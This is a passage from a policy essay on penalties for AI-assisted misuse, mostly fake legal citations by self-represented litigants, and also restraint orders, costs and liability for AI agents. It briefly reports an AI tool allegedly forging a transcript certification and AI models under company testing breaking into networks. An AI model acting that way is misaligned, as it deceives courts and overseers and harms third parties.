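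The judge also said that the rate per citation will double each time the court has to deal with the problem again, so another 29 false citations would cost $5,800, and 29 more after that $11,600. A rate per citation has an advantage over a lump sum because each extra fake case adds to the total. This matters with an agent, which can produce more material at almost no cost to its user. But doubling the rate adds no further deterrence once the total exceeds what Kimmel can pay.

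In *Obi v. Cook County* (2026), a case in the federal court in Chicago, the judge at first excused the plaintiff for a brief containing at least 17 fake cases, quotations and statements of law or fact. Twelve days after losing the case on 18 November 2025, she filed a motion asking the judge to change the judgment. Her opponents identified 13 false items in it. She also attributed a sentence to the judge's own earlier order that does not appear there. In a later reply, she used an invented quotation about when Rule 11 sanctions are available.

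On 7 April 2026 the judge struck out the motion and the replies and ordered her to pay the court $5,000 within two weeks. The reasoning in the original order twice gives the sum as $9,750, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for "Egregious, Repeated, and Ongoing" AI Hallucinations* quotes it with $5,000 throughout, so the judge probably corrected the order. The judge did not explain either sum, but $9,750 is $750 for each of the 13 items. In *Allen*, which the judge cited, a self-represented plaintiff had to pay $1,500 for at least two false items, which implies the same rate.

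| Case | False items | Sum | Sum per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimmel | 29 | $2,900 | $100 |
| Allen | At least 2 | $1,500 | At most $750 |
| Obi, sum in the original reasoning | 13 | $9,750 | $750 |
| Obi, sum ordered | 13 | $5,000 | $385 |

Another Michigan judge had charged a self-represented litigant $200 per citation in September 2025. Some variation is reasonable, since Obi's second set of errors followed an earlier set and her arguments depended on them. But Kimmel had also ignored a warning, and he paid the lowest rate in the table. A litigant would learn little from these cases about the likely penalty.

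Like the lawyers who filed more fake cases after a warning, Kimmel and Obi repeated the misuse before anyone had fined them, so their cases don't show whether a fine works better. Kimmel had been explicitly told to check his citations, whereas Obi's opponents had listed her errors and the judge had let them pass. She may have taken that to mean the errors did not matter much.

In *Dineen/Shibata v. Kotchka* (Furuya, 2026), Kotchka appealed against a court's decision to accept his mother's will and put his sister in charge of the estate. Six of the eight citations in his opening brief were defective, including two to cases that do not exist. The Arizona Court of Appeals ordered him to give a written explanation and then to testify under oath. He admitted that he had used AI and had not checked what it produced. He had not looked at the free guides for self-represented litigants on the court's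 website.

The judges thanked him for his candour but held that his indifference to whether the citations were real amounted to bad faith. They also weighed heavily against him that he neither corrected his brief nor offered to withdraw the appeal, even after his sister's lawyers pointed out the errors in their brief and the judges questioned him about them at the hearing. He lost the appeal on 15 July 2026, and the court ordered him to pay the ordinary costs of the appeal and the part of his sister's legal fees that the false citations had caused. The judges took his lack of legal training into account when choosing the sanction, but held that it did not excuse him.

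A California appeal court went further on 27 August 2026, in *Varma v. The Bank of New York Mellon*. California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026) reports that the court ordered a married couple who had relied on nonexistent authorities and fabricated quotations to pay the other side's reasonable fees for the appeal. The couple admitted the errors and apologised, but according to *Appeal Sanctions* (2026), a post on a blog about attorney's fees in California, they also contradicted themselves, which damaged their credibility. California's approach produces a larger bill than Arizona's and avoids arguments about which hours the fake cases wasted, but it ties the payment less closely to the misuse.

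Other courts have only issued warnings. In *Sheerer v. Panas*, decided by the California Court of Appeal in March 2026, a self-represented man blamed an AI tool for false quotations and nonexistent cases. *Sanctions* (2026), from the same blog, explains that the court published a warning to other litigants but imposed no sanction. The Indiana Lawyer's *AI use by pro se litigants presents challenges for courts* describes an Indiana couple, the Wilcoxes, who used 14 fabricated cases in an appeal and received only a caution. Frank Emmert, a law professor at Indiana University, told the newspaper that such leniency was "an open invitation" to try it, since litigants may win if they aren't caught and are only cautioned if they are.

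That argument would be right if being told off were the only consequence. The Wilcoxes also lost their appeal, because the court could find no argument in their brief that it was able to review. Fake citations can help a person only if the opponent and the judge both miss them, and they can ruin a good case if either notices. But the threat of losing does little to deter a person whose case was hopeless anyway, or who mainly wants to run up the other side's legal bill.

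The case of Brownfield, the Oklahoma plaintiff who argued that people without legal training deserve more leniency, shows how hard it is to tell whether a penalty caused any later improvement. His opponents asked for $7,000, but the judge fined him $500 and warned of a harsher penalty next time. His attempt to overturn the fine failed in April 2026. Bloomberg Government reported that, according to court filings, he had completed an $1,800 course on AI hallucinations and ethics before he was fined. If his later filings are accurate, the reason could be the course, the dispute with his opponents, or the fine.

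The clearest examples of people who repeat the misuse after a fine are lawyers. In March 2026, a federal judge found new citation errors by two lawyers whom the court had already fined $3,000 each. The judge wrote that the earlier sanctions had had "little, if any, remedial impact" and ordered the lawyers and their client to show why they should not pay $5,000, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. A month later, another judge fined a New Jersey lawyer $5,000 for a second set of invented citations, after the lawyer had proposed $950 as a "modest deterrent penalty" (Bloomberg Government's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026)). These lawyers risked their licences as well as money. A fine of a few thousand dollars clearly does not stop everyone, though these cases don't show how many other lawyers a similar fine did stop.

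### Collecting the money

The rulings against Kimmel and Obi end with an order to pay, so they cannot show whether either paid or later filed accurate papers. Later entries in the docket, the court's running record of each case, would show both. In the Arizona and California appeals, the judges ruled before anyone had set the amount.

In England, an opponent who wins a costs order has to enforce it. The opponent can apply for bailiffs to take the debtor's goods, for deductions from wages, or for a charge on the debtor's home. Each takes time and money. A company owed £800 by someone without a job or a house may sensibly give up.

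A US federal judge can treat refusal to pay a sanction as contempt, which may bring more fines or even jail. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the party seeking a contempt order must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the person knew of the court's order and disobeyed it. The person can then avoid contempt by showing "categorically and in detail" why he is unable to comply. The threat of contempt therefore works on someone who is withholding money, like some of the people in the earlier trial who paid their fines when they faced jail, but not on someone who really has none.

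Collection can be slow even from lawyers, who have incomes and fixed addresses. In *Davis et al v. Detroit Downtown Development Authority et al* (2021), a lawyer missed the deadline to pay $13,506 and did not ask for relief. After his opponents complained, the same Michigan court ordered him to explain himself. A New York lawyer who filed AI-generated citations gave the opposing lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect, so a judge ordered him to pay them nearly $39,000 (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

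The earlier formula for when misuse pays needs one more term to cover this. If q is the chance that anyone collects the money, misuse pays when

G > p × q × S.

If, hypothetically, the chance of detection is 50% and the chance of collection is 30%, a $2,900 fine has an expected cost of $435. The court could double this by raising the fine to $5,800 or by collecting 60% of its fines. Unlike a higher fine, better collection does not increase the burden on people who already pay. It can also be cheap. In a British trial that Laura Haynes and colleagues published in 2013, text messages to people with overdue court fines increased payments, and messages that used the person's name worked best.

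If a litigant has no money, his case may be the only thing a judge can take from him. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that in an Illinois appeal over a disability pension, the court struck out a self-represented man's brief and dismissed his appeal because of fictitious citations. A litigant's case can work somewhat like a professional's licence, since it is something valuable he can lose through misconduct. But its value is unrelated to how bad the misconduct was, so a man with a strong pension claim loses far more through dismissal than someone with a worthless claim, even if their briefs contained the same fake citations. Once the case has ended, the judge can no longer use this penalty but may restrict further filings.

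### Buckland's proposal

Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor, argued at a conference on costs in September 2026 that English judges already have the powers they need (So, 2026, *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation*). The expense of paying a lawyer used to limit long-winded submissions, he said, but AI has removed that limit. He thinks the costs rules should impose a new one. He wants a clear statement that producing documents with AI counts as conduct under Part 44, but no special rules for AI.

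At the start of a case, the court would tell litigants that they may use AI but must check every authority and factual statement, keep documents proportionate, and leave out irrelevant or repetitive material. It would also warn them that unreasonable expense caused by AI could affect costs. If a problem arose later, the judge would distinguish uninformed use from irresponsible use. Buckland said that someone who honestly believes an AI tool's statement of the law may need education, whereas someone who keeps relying on an authority after learning that it does not exist is "behaving very differently."

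The notice could reach people who miss the publicity. In early 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, complained that AI-invented citations had become a bigger problem despite news stories, training sessions and pleas from judges. That case involved a lawyer, and lawyers are the people most likely to hear these warnings. Someone bringing a first claim about a lost deposit has probably never heard of Kimmel. A fine against one self-represented litigant is therefore unlikely to deter many others unless courts tell them about it directly.

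Kotchka's failure to read the free guides on the court's website suggests that posting a notice online would not be enough. A court could send the notice with the first document in the case and ask each litigant to sign it. A litigant who had signed could not easily claim later to be uninformed.

Buckland's two categories leave out the careless user, who knows the rule and still doesn't check. Kotchka fits the description of irresponsible use because he stood by his brief after learning that some of its cases did not exist. Kimmel and Obi, by contrast, filed new fake citations after the old ones had come to light, and may have believed each new batch was real. A judge could reasonably treat that as irresponsible too, because both had good reason to distrust the source, but Buckland's example does not settle the question.

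The main objection to costs orders is that they could frighten people away from court. In *Wilcox*, the Indiana judges recognised that self-represented litigants usually lack the research databases that lawyers use to verify cases. Sir Colin Birss, who became head of civil justice in England and Wales in November 2026, has said that many people who use chatbots for legal help "would never see a real lawyer" and that their cases are often clearer as a result (Rose, 2026, *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*). A tenant with £600 in the bank might drop a good claim after reading a warning about costs, even though she would have checked her citations, and nobody would record that the policy had deterred her.

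Leniency also costs the opponent money. Kotchka's sister had to hire lawyers to answer an appeal unsupported by valid authority and attend an extra hearing. In a dispute between relatives or former partners, the person paying for that work may be no richer than the person who caused it.

How far costs orders discourage good claims depends largely on what triggers them. A penalty for using AI would apply even to a careful tenant, while a penalty for failing to check would spare her if she looked up each case, which she can often do for free. Shavell's argument for a negligence rule where people have few assets also supports penalizing the failure to check. Checking that a case exists is easy, but judging whether it supports an argument is much harder for a person without training. A fair standard for unregulated users would therefore be strict about citing invented cases and more lenient about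 misunderstanding real ones.

Buckland's plan does little about people who cannot pay. Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, told the Law Gazette that courts can deal with law firms through their ethical standards but that litigants in person are "more difficult", because for them this kind of litigation "will be cost-free". That is true only of litigants who have nothing to take or whose opponents never collect, but a costs warning is least likely to deter them.

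English rule-makers have not yet decided what to tell litigants in person. The Civil Justice Council's final report on AI in court documents, published in October 2026, relied mainly on lawyers' professional responsibility and their regulators. People without lawyers were outside the working group's remit, but the Council recommended considering guidance for them "as a matter of urgency," according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Such guidance could include Buckland's notice.

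Costs orders are well suited to the volume of material that agents produce. If an agent sends an opponent's solicitor 200 documents during a case, reading them at ten minutes each and £250 an hour costs about £8,300. A costs order can rise with that bill, whereas a fixed fine stays the same. But a court can make a costs order only when there is a case, a named party and a judge, so it couldn't make one if the same agent sent 200 messages to a landlord's employer and nobody sued.

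### The people who stop

Published rulings overstate how often warnings fail. When a litigant files fake citations a second time, the judge has reason to write about the first. When a litigant heeds a warning, it may be only a single line in an unreported order.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose judges warn 200 litigants, and 15 of them are caught again. All 15 second incidents lead to published rulings that mention the earlier warning, but only 25 of the other 185 warnings appear in a published ruling. Someone who reads every published ruling will find 40 warned litigants, 15 of whom were caught again, and calculate a repeat rate of 37.5% when the true rate is 7.5%.

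Penalties also look more effective than they are because most people without lawyers probably have only one case and stop filing when it ends, as the high share of first-time plaintiffs Cohen-Sasson found suggests. If few of them sue again, few can repeat the misuse, whatever the judge does. A good study would therefore count false citations per later filing and leave out people who never filed again.

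In a February 2026 article for Bloomberg Government, Oliver Roberts, a law professor who runs an AI company, asked Congress to require US courts to publish figures on AI sanctions. He pointed to bankruptcy cases, where the courts' central office already has to publish yearly statistics on sanctions against debtors' lawyers. He would extend an existing law on judicial statistics to cover AI. Judges would keep full discretion over whether to impose a penalty and would only have to report the ones they imposed. Roberts also wants the data to be used to test whether orders requiring people to disclose AI use reduce fake citations.

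His plan would give a much better count of penalties, but it needs additions to measure their effect. The bankruptcy statistics cover lawyers, so Congress would have to make clear that the new statistics include self-represented litigants. They would also need to include warnings, so that researchers could compare people who were fined with people who were only warned. Finally, courts would have to record what each person paid. Otherwise researchers would count an ignored $5,000 order as a $5,000 penalty.

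Many federal courts assign cases to judges largely at random, so researchers could use those records to compare litigants who drew different judges. Some judges fine people for a first set of fake citations and others warn them. If the litigants who drew stricter judges went on to file fewer fake citations, the stricter approach would be a likely cause. The comparison would have to account for judges who both fine more and dismiss cases sooner, since dismissal also reduces later filings.

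A randomised trial would need fewer people. It would need about 200 litigants who file again in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the repeat rate from 20% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. Charlotin's database holds hundreds of US entries for self-represented litigants, so a trial across many courts could plausibly find enough within a few years. Judges might object to leaving a fine to chance, but they could give everyone the same warning and randomise only whether it stated how much the next false citation would cost the litigant, as the warning from Kimmel's judge did.

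## Court orders that restrict further filing

A filing restriction works mainly by incapacitation, because the court office can refuse the litigant's next application. Unlike a costs order, which a litigant with no money can ignore, it does not depend on what the person owns, fears or understands.

An order restricting further filing also spares the opponent the work of responding. Kitzinger (2026) describes the English version as a gatekeeper and discusses a father's applications in the Court of Protection, which decides matters for adults who lack mental capacity. The judge declined to make an order against him. Under one, any application he made without permission would have failed automatically, and the local authority would not have had to answer it. For someone who litigates to run up the other side's legal bill, such an order removes much of the gain from misuse, whereas a fine only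 adds to the litigant's own costs.

### Civil restraint orders in England

An English judge can make a civil restraint order against someone whose claims or applications are "totally without merit", meaning they have no rational basis on which to succeed. An application is a request within a case, such as one for more time. It can be totally without merit even if the person made it honestly. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 3C* provides for three types of order.

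| Order | Trigger | What needs permission | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Two or more applications totally without merit | Further applications in the same case | Until the case ends, unless the judge decides otherwise |
| Extended | Persistent claims or applications totally without merit | Claims and applications connected with the same dispute, in the courts the order names | Up to three years, renewable for up to three more each time |
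| General | Continued persistence, where an extended order would not be enough | All claims and applications in the courts the order names | Same as an extended order |

Any judge can make a limited order, but only a senior judge can make an extended or general one. Each time judges dismiss a claim or application as totally without merit, they must record that fact and consider a restraint order, even if nobody has asked for one. An extended order requires at least three claims or applications that were totally without merit, and the judge must still decide whether the person is acting persistently.

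Each order names the judge who can give permission to file. Before applying, the person must send the other side a notice explaining the proposed application and allow at least seven days for a response. The named judge then decides without a hearing. If the person skips these steps, the application fails without anyone having to deal with it. Disobeying the order can also be contempt of court. 1 Crown Office Row's *Order 20.2* (2018), a template for family cases, begins with a warning that disobedience may lead to prison.

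The rules do not limit how many times someone can request permission. If someone keeps making hopeless requests, a judge can take away the right to appeal against refusals, but an AI agent could still draft a new request every day. The named judge would have to read them all, and the opponent would keep receiving notices. A cap of, say, one request a month, with an exception for emergencies, would prevent this.

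A court can restrict further filing whether or not the person has money. In 2026 a judge made a three-year extended order against Kevin-Gerald Stanford, a co-founder of the fashion retailer AllSaints, who was bankrupt when he tried to overturn a 2022 ruling about the ownership of its shares (Solicitors Journal's *Stanford v Klotho Brands*).

US federal judges use a pre-filing injunction, which also requires a person to get permission before filing. Their power comes from the All Writs Act, a broad statute on court orders that sets no tiers or time limits. In *De Long v. Hennessey* (1990), the Ninth Circuit held that a judge must give the person notice and a chance to object, list the filings that justify the injunction, find that they were frivolous or harassing, and word the restriction narrowly. Some states set fixed thresholds. In California, for example, a person who loses five cases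 within seven years without a lawyer can be restricted. An English judge can make a limited order much sooner, after two meritless applications in a single case.

### Taiwo: a restraint order alongside false citations

Constable (2025) made a limited order in *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Limited*, a case that had already lasted many years. Taiwo had proved in 2018 that a lettings company harassed her over five days in 2010 while trying to evict her. She then sought about £2 million, but another judge dismissed the whole claim because she had been fundamentally dishonest. A man named Diamond was her litigation friend, a person who conducts a case for someone who lacks the capacity to do so.

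Taiwo's side had made at least 30 applications in the case. After the dismissal, they sent the High Court repeated versions of the grounds of appeal and written arguments. They sent one 36-page argument, an entirely different version five days later, and another the day after that. Court fees did not deter them, because Taiwo qualified for a waiver every time.

The last of those versions cited a Court of Appeal case that does not exist. The judge had no doubt that the citation came from AI. An earlier argument, signed by Diamond, cited another nonexistent case. Diamond said he had stepped back from the case when Taiwo filed the later document and that various people had helped her with it. The judge rejected this as "wholly untrue".

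The judge based the restraint order against Taiwo on two hopeless applications and the many versions of the same documents. He counted the false citations when he ordered her to pay most of her opponent's costs, but did not list them among his reasons for the restraint. *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, nevertheless treats them as part of the conduct behind the restraint order.

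The power therefore fits AI misuse imperfectly. An application that has some chance of success does not count towards a restraint order, even if it cites 20 fake cases. The judge has to respond with a costs order or strike the document out. A restraint order also does not stop other kinds of paperwork. Just before Constable gave judgment, the court received a witness statement that he had told the parties not to send. The rules restrict only claims and applications, so a person under an order can still have an agent send the court statements and emails.

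The order bound Diamond as well as Taiwo, because a "party" can include the person who is actually directing the case. In July 2026 another High Court judge restrained both a company and its director, according to Solicitors Journal's *Irama v Formark*. The same approach could cover someone who tells an agent to file papers in a relative's name, if the judge can identify who gave the instructions.

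### When the licence has already gone

Disbarment stopped Willie Joe Jones, the former Florida lawyer who filed more than 70 documents, from representing other people. He could still represent himself until the appeal court required a Florida lawyer to sign his papers. Hill reports that the judges wrote, "Abusive AI filing poses a serious threat to the orderly administration of justice."

Under the order, Jones can file only papers signed by a lawyer, who takes responsibility for them and can face discipline if they contain invented cases. This saves judges from reading requests for permission. But if Jones cannot afford a lawyer, or no lawyer will take the case, he cannot file at all, whereas an English litigant could still ask the named judge for permission. Florida's Supreme Court held in *State v. Spencer* (1999) that courts must give people notice and a chance to respond before banning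 them from filing for themselves.

Jones shows that courts keep some power over a person after a profession has used up its own, but that they may use it late. The ban came about 19 months after the flood of documents began.

### Lodhia: a general order and a contempt referral

*Amar Lodhia v Twelve Trees (Bromley-By-Bow) Management Company Limited & Ors* (Linden, 2026) concerned a man who had already been under a general order. A judge had imposed it for two years in November 2022, after nine hopeless applications in at least three courts. In May 2025, about six months after it ended, Lodhia, who was by then bankrupt, brought a defamation claim over a newsletter that criticised his activities on the housing estate where he was a leaseholder.

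Lodhia later dropped the claim, and Linden ordered him to pay the defendants' costs. The judge thought he "plainly has no intention of paying". He also found that Lodhia had fabricated letters, altered a court order, given false evidence and made eight applications that were totally without merit. Linden made a general order for three years because an extended order would have covered only matters connected with the newsletter dispute, and Lodhia was already suing or threatening other people over other things. Lodhia offered a confidential promise instead, but the judge wanted the restriction on the public record.

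AI probably helped with the volume of documents. Linden noted that Lodhia produced long, detailed documents "remarkably rapidly" and thought he may well have used AI. There were 27 witness statements by the end. According to Solicitors Journal's *High Court imposes civil restraint order on Amar Lodhia over fabricated evidence*, Lodhia also repeatedly blamed AI tools for errors, but the judge rejected that explanation. The worst findings concern deliberate deception, which he could have carried out without AI.

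The judge also asked the Attorney General's Office to consider bringing contempt proceedings or involving the police. Contempt is one of the few penalties that can hurt a person with no licence and no money, because it can lead to prison. It covers disobeying court orders and some kinds of dishonesty, such as knowingly making false statements in a witness statement. It is therefore a poor fit for uninformed users, and for careless users who honestly believed the AI tool's output.

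Contempt is also hard to use. Linden made his findings on the civil standard of more likely than not, while contempt must be proved to the criminal standard. The defendants had declined to bring contempt proceedings because of the cost. Even after such serious findings, another public official had to decide whether to start a new case.

The judge could act more directly against a barrister who supervised Lodhia's work as a legal consultant and had assisted him in the case. He referred the barrister to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, for investigation. Lodhia was studying law and had joined one of the barristers' professional societies in June 2026, so he had a future licence to protect. But his misconduct continued up to the July hearing.

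### Certificates, disclosure and page limits

Some courts impose lighter conditions before anyone has done anything wrong. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Assisted Pro Se Litigation Requires Early In-House Scrutiny* (2026), an article by a mortgage lender's in-house lawyer, describes orders in two Florida judicial circuits that require self-represented litigants to disclose their use of generative AI and certify that they have independently checked their citations and factual statements. A false certificate can lead to sanctions. The article advises companies to ask for a similar order at the start of every case against someone without a lawyer. A lender has an interest in that advice, because each condition gives it another ground for attacking a borrower's papers.

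A certificate warns uninformed users, as a signed notice at the start of a case does. It also forces careless users to either check or make a false statement. However, the legal duty to check already exists, and the Fifth Circuit decided in 2024 not to require a certificate.

A Nova Scotia appeal over parenting time and child support shows how a certificate can fail. Mach (2026), in *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal after he blames AI*, explains that the father had to file a transcript of his trial and a certificate stating that he had ordered it from a certified court reporter. He filed both, but the transcript was incomplete. The court gave him another chance instead of dismissing the appeal. His next transcript had 39 discrepancies from one the mother's lawyer had ordered independently, and the transcriber named on it said she had neither prepared nor certified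 it.

The father admitted giving several AI tools access to case files on his computer. He said that AI had copied a real certification from another transcript without his knowledge. Justice Gogan replied that the case was "not about a rogue AI tool" and dismissed the appeal in August 2026. She called his conduct "non-compliance well disguised as compliance". If his account was true, an agent had supplied the certification that was supposed to prove a human had done the work. A court could avoid this by having the transcriber send it the transcript directly.

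Disclosure of AI use is less informative than a certificate. A litigant may use AI and check every citation, or copy a fake case from a website without using AI. Disclosure may also make judges suspicious of honest users, which gives others a reason not to disclose. A chat history would reveal more. If it showed that a chatbot had warned the user about a doubtful case, the judge could rule out an innocent mistake. But a litigant may have used the same conversation to plan the case, and courts sometimes let litigants withhold such preparation from the other side.

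Page limits restrict volume directly, without anyone having to establish who or what wrote the document. The Law Gazette describes a claimant who asked an employment tribunal to reconsider an award and sent it four documents totalling 47 pages. The judge thought AI had written them and said it was easier for the tribunal when people used their own words in a single document. In *Hancox v Kenneth Sutherland and Others*, a 2026 Employment Appeal Tribunal case that Employment Cases Update lists under *practice and procedure*, a man appealing against the striking out of his claim used ChatGPT to create a 300-page skeleton argument (the written outline of what a party will argue at a hearing). A judge would need ten hours to read it at two minutes a page.

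The US federal appeal rules normally limit a party's main brief to 13,000 words unless the court permits more. A clerk or a computer can enforce that limit before a judge opens the document. A word limit would also have to cover attachments and replacement versions, since the claimant who filed 47 pages spread them over four documents and Taiwo's side kept sending new drafts. It need not stop people who write badly from making their case, because they can use an AI tool to shorten a document as easily as to lengthen one.

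Even without an order restricting filings, judges can shorten their replies. In *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*, the October 2026 ruling from British Columbia, Justice Griffin wrote that judges will not always have time to explain at length why an AI-generated argument is baseless. She was concerned about long, incomprehensible and increasingly aggressive documents, though Mach notes that the judge did not identify any particular AI error in the case. Amy Salyzyn, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, pointed out that judges still have to receive such material and consider how to deal with it. Shorter explanations save time, but a person who honestly believed the chatbot may learn less from them and try the same argument again.

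A court could also forbid a litigant from using AI at all. The law firm Nockolds reports in *Will Employment Tribunals Ban The Use Of AI?* that this has happened in Australia but not in British employment tribunals. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, because a judge can rarely prove who wrote a paragraph. It would also take help away from people who cannot afford a lawyer.

### Evidence on later filings

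There seems to be no study that compares people under restraint orders with similar people who were not. Among the recent cases, Lodhia's comes closest to a before-and-after record. He brought a new claim within months of his first order ending, as one would expect if the order had prevented him from filing without changing his mind. But Linden did not say how often Lodhia had sought permission while the order was in force, and when someone stays away from court after an order expires, there is no second judgment to record it.

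Opponents do not always expect the effect of these orders to last. Financial Remedies Journal's *Galbraith-Marten v De Renee (Extension of Extended Civil Restraint Order)* describes a 2025 application to extend one in a long-running financial dispute between former partners.

Better figures exist for a much broader restriction, the US Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, which made it harder for prisoners to sue in federal court. Among other things, it required them to pay filing fees by instalments. Prisoners with three cases dismissed as frivolous, malicious or legally inadequate generally had to pay the whole fee in advance. Margo Schlanger's *Inmate Litigation* (2003) found that prisoners' federal civil filings fell by 43% between 1995 and 2001, while the number of people incarcerated rose by 23%.

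This is good evidence that restrictions can reduce filing by people with very little money. It does not show how much the three-case rule contributed, because Congress introduced several restrictions at once and most applied to all prisoners. Schlanger also concluded that the Act made strong cases harder to bring and win. A drop in filings is therefore a poor measure of success unless someone also checks what kinds of cases disappeared.

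Researchers could gather better evidence in England quite cheaply. Judges there must consider a restraint order whenever they find a filing totally without merit, so people who came close to an order but did not receive one form a natural comparison group. Researchers could follow both groups for several years. Comparing each person's filings before and after an order would mislead on its own, because judges tend to act when someone is filing unusually often, and some of those people would have slowed down anyway.

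The most useful measures would be the number of requests for permission during the order and the number of new claims after it ends, including claims in tribunals and other courts.

### The reach of an order and the right to be heard

A High Court judge's restraint order under these rules covers the High Court and the County Court. It does not automatically cover employment tribunals, where much of the recorded British misuse occurs, although the High Court has sometimes used its inherent powers to restrict tribunal claims. Nor does it stop anyone from using an agent against an ombudsman, a local council or an opponent's employer.

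Restraint orders also do little about a general rise in cases. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that the backlog of individual claims grew by 55% to 64,000 in the year to March, and that judges warned AI was adding to the volume and complexity of submissions. If most of the new claimants are filing for the first time, as Cohen-Sasson's American figures suggest is common, few will have the record that a restraint order requires. Page limits and certificates can apply to them from their first case.

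These orders can also come too late, because a judge has to rule on at least two hopeless applications before making even a limited one. That was a reasonable safeguard when each application took a weekend to write, but an agent could file 50 before the judge had read the second. Courts could automatically pause a person's filings for a short time once they exceed a set number of applications in a week. During the pause, a judge would decide whether a longer restriction is necessary. The threshold would have to be high enough to spare people in complicated cases, and urgent requests, such as one to stop an eviction, would need an exemption.

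Any such restriction can block good claims as well as bad ones, and a persistent litigant may still have a good claim. The first judge found that Taiwo had in fact suffered harassment. Lodhia won a separate data protection claim against the estate's managing agents by default because they filed no defence. A default judgment does not show that a claim is sound, however. Someone with a mental illness or little education may also struggle to explain why a new application deserves permission, particularly on paper.

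Defenders of restraint orders reply that the person can still ask for permission to file. This is a strong reply where a judge reads the request promptly and the procedure is simple enough for someone without a lawyer. English law also requires judges to consider an order's impact on the person before making it. The reply is weaker in Florida, where Jones needs a lawyer's signature, and anywhere that judges almost never grant permission. Courts should publish how many requests they receive and how many they grant. If judges refuse nearly all of them, researchers could ask independent lawyers to check a sample for good claims.

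## Statutory fines, prosecution and police warnings

When an agent harms someone outside a court case, a victim or public authority must first identify the user, because no judge already knows who it is. The victim or authority must then show that the user is legally responsible, and finally collect the money or secure a conviction.

### Responsibility for an agent's acts

The law treats an AI agent as a tool that cannot owe money or go to prison, so a victim has to sue a person or a company. Air Canada tried to avoid liability for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares by suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

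California has since ruled out a similar argument by statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system alleged to have caused harm from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Because it includes anyone who "used" the system, the section applies to ordinary people as well as companies.

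AB 316 does not make users automatically liable. Californians already had a duty to take ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill, and a victim of careless use still has to prove that the user failed to take it. The user can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. The tenant whose agent sent 60 emails to the landlord's employer cannot defend himself by saying that the agent acted alone, but he can say that no reasonable person would have expected it. That argument is much weaker if it happens again, because he has now seen what the agent does. Even a warning that carries no penalty can therefore make later misuse easier to prove.

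Criminal law depends more on what the user intended. Under US federal law, a person who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself is guilty of that crime. Someone who tells an agent to break into a company's network cannot claim as a defence that the break-in was carried out by software.

Careless users are harder to prosecute. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) describes break-ins by AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing. Some legal experts thought criminal investigators would face an extremely high burden, because there was no evidence that anyone had designed the models to hack. A user whose agent breaks into a website while doing a harmless errand could make the same argument. Jack Nelson, a security executive, compared the companies to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. His comparison is an argument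 about negligence, which is usually enough for a civil claim but not for a hacking conviction. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the main US hacking statute to "AI agent operators".

### A suspect in Seoul and a hacker without a name

In October 2026 police in Seoul announced the arrest of seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million personal records from about 90 organisations, including hospitals and private schools. The group demanded 360 million won from 38 of them, an average of about 9.5 million won (several thousand dollars) each, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). Police sent the alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old man, to prosecutors on 23 October. He faces charges of extortion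 and breaking South Korea's law on information networks, but no court had ruled on the charges when police announced the arrests.

The police account shows how much an agent may have increased the man's hacking. According to the Taiwanese report *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026), he began with ordinary software that scans websites for weaknesses. At the end of August he started using an AI coding agent and an automated system for simulated break-ins. He then got into 60 companies in 44 days, or about 40 a month. In the previous year he had got into about 30, fewer than three a month. Some of the increase may reflect practice, since he had been hacking for a year and had once worked for a security company.

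If police still take as many months to identify a hacker as they did before, an AI agent multiplies the harm done before then. More victims should give police more evidence, but only 15 organisations had reported losses by the time of the announcement.

In another campaign that month, a security researcher watched an unidentified person use AI agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) describes the person only as a Chinese-speaking hacker. According to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026), researchers put the cost at about $5,000. That is less than $50 per company. At that price, a hacker needs only a few victims to pay, and even a very long prison sentence adds little deterrence if the chance of arrest is close to zero.

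### Robocalls and ticket bots

Regulators were fining people for automated misuse long before AI agents existed. Robocalls, in which a computer dials a number and plays a recorded message, closely resemble an agent contacting thousands of strangers. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can fine the callers, but it has to ask the Justice Department to sue those who don't pay.

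Before 2019, the US FCC generally could not fine a caller who held no FCC licence until it had sent a formal warning and the caller had then broken the rules again. Congress removed this requirement for illegal robocalls that year.

Collecting the fines has been a bigger problem. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208.4 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which sues telemarketers in court and can ask a judge to freeze their assets early, had done better.

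| Penalties | Ordered | Collected or payable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC robocall fines, 2015 to early 2019 | $208.4 million | $6,790 | 0.003% |
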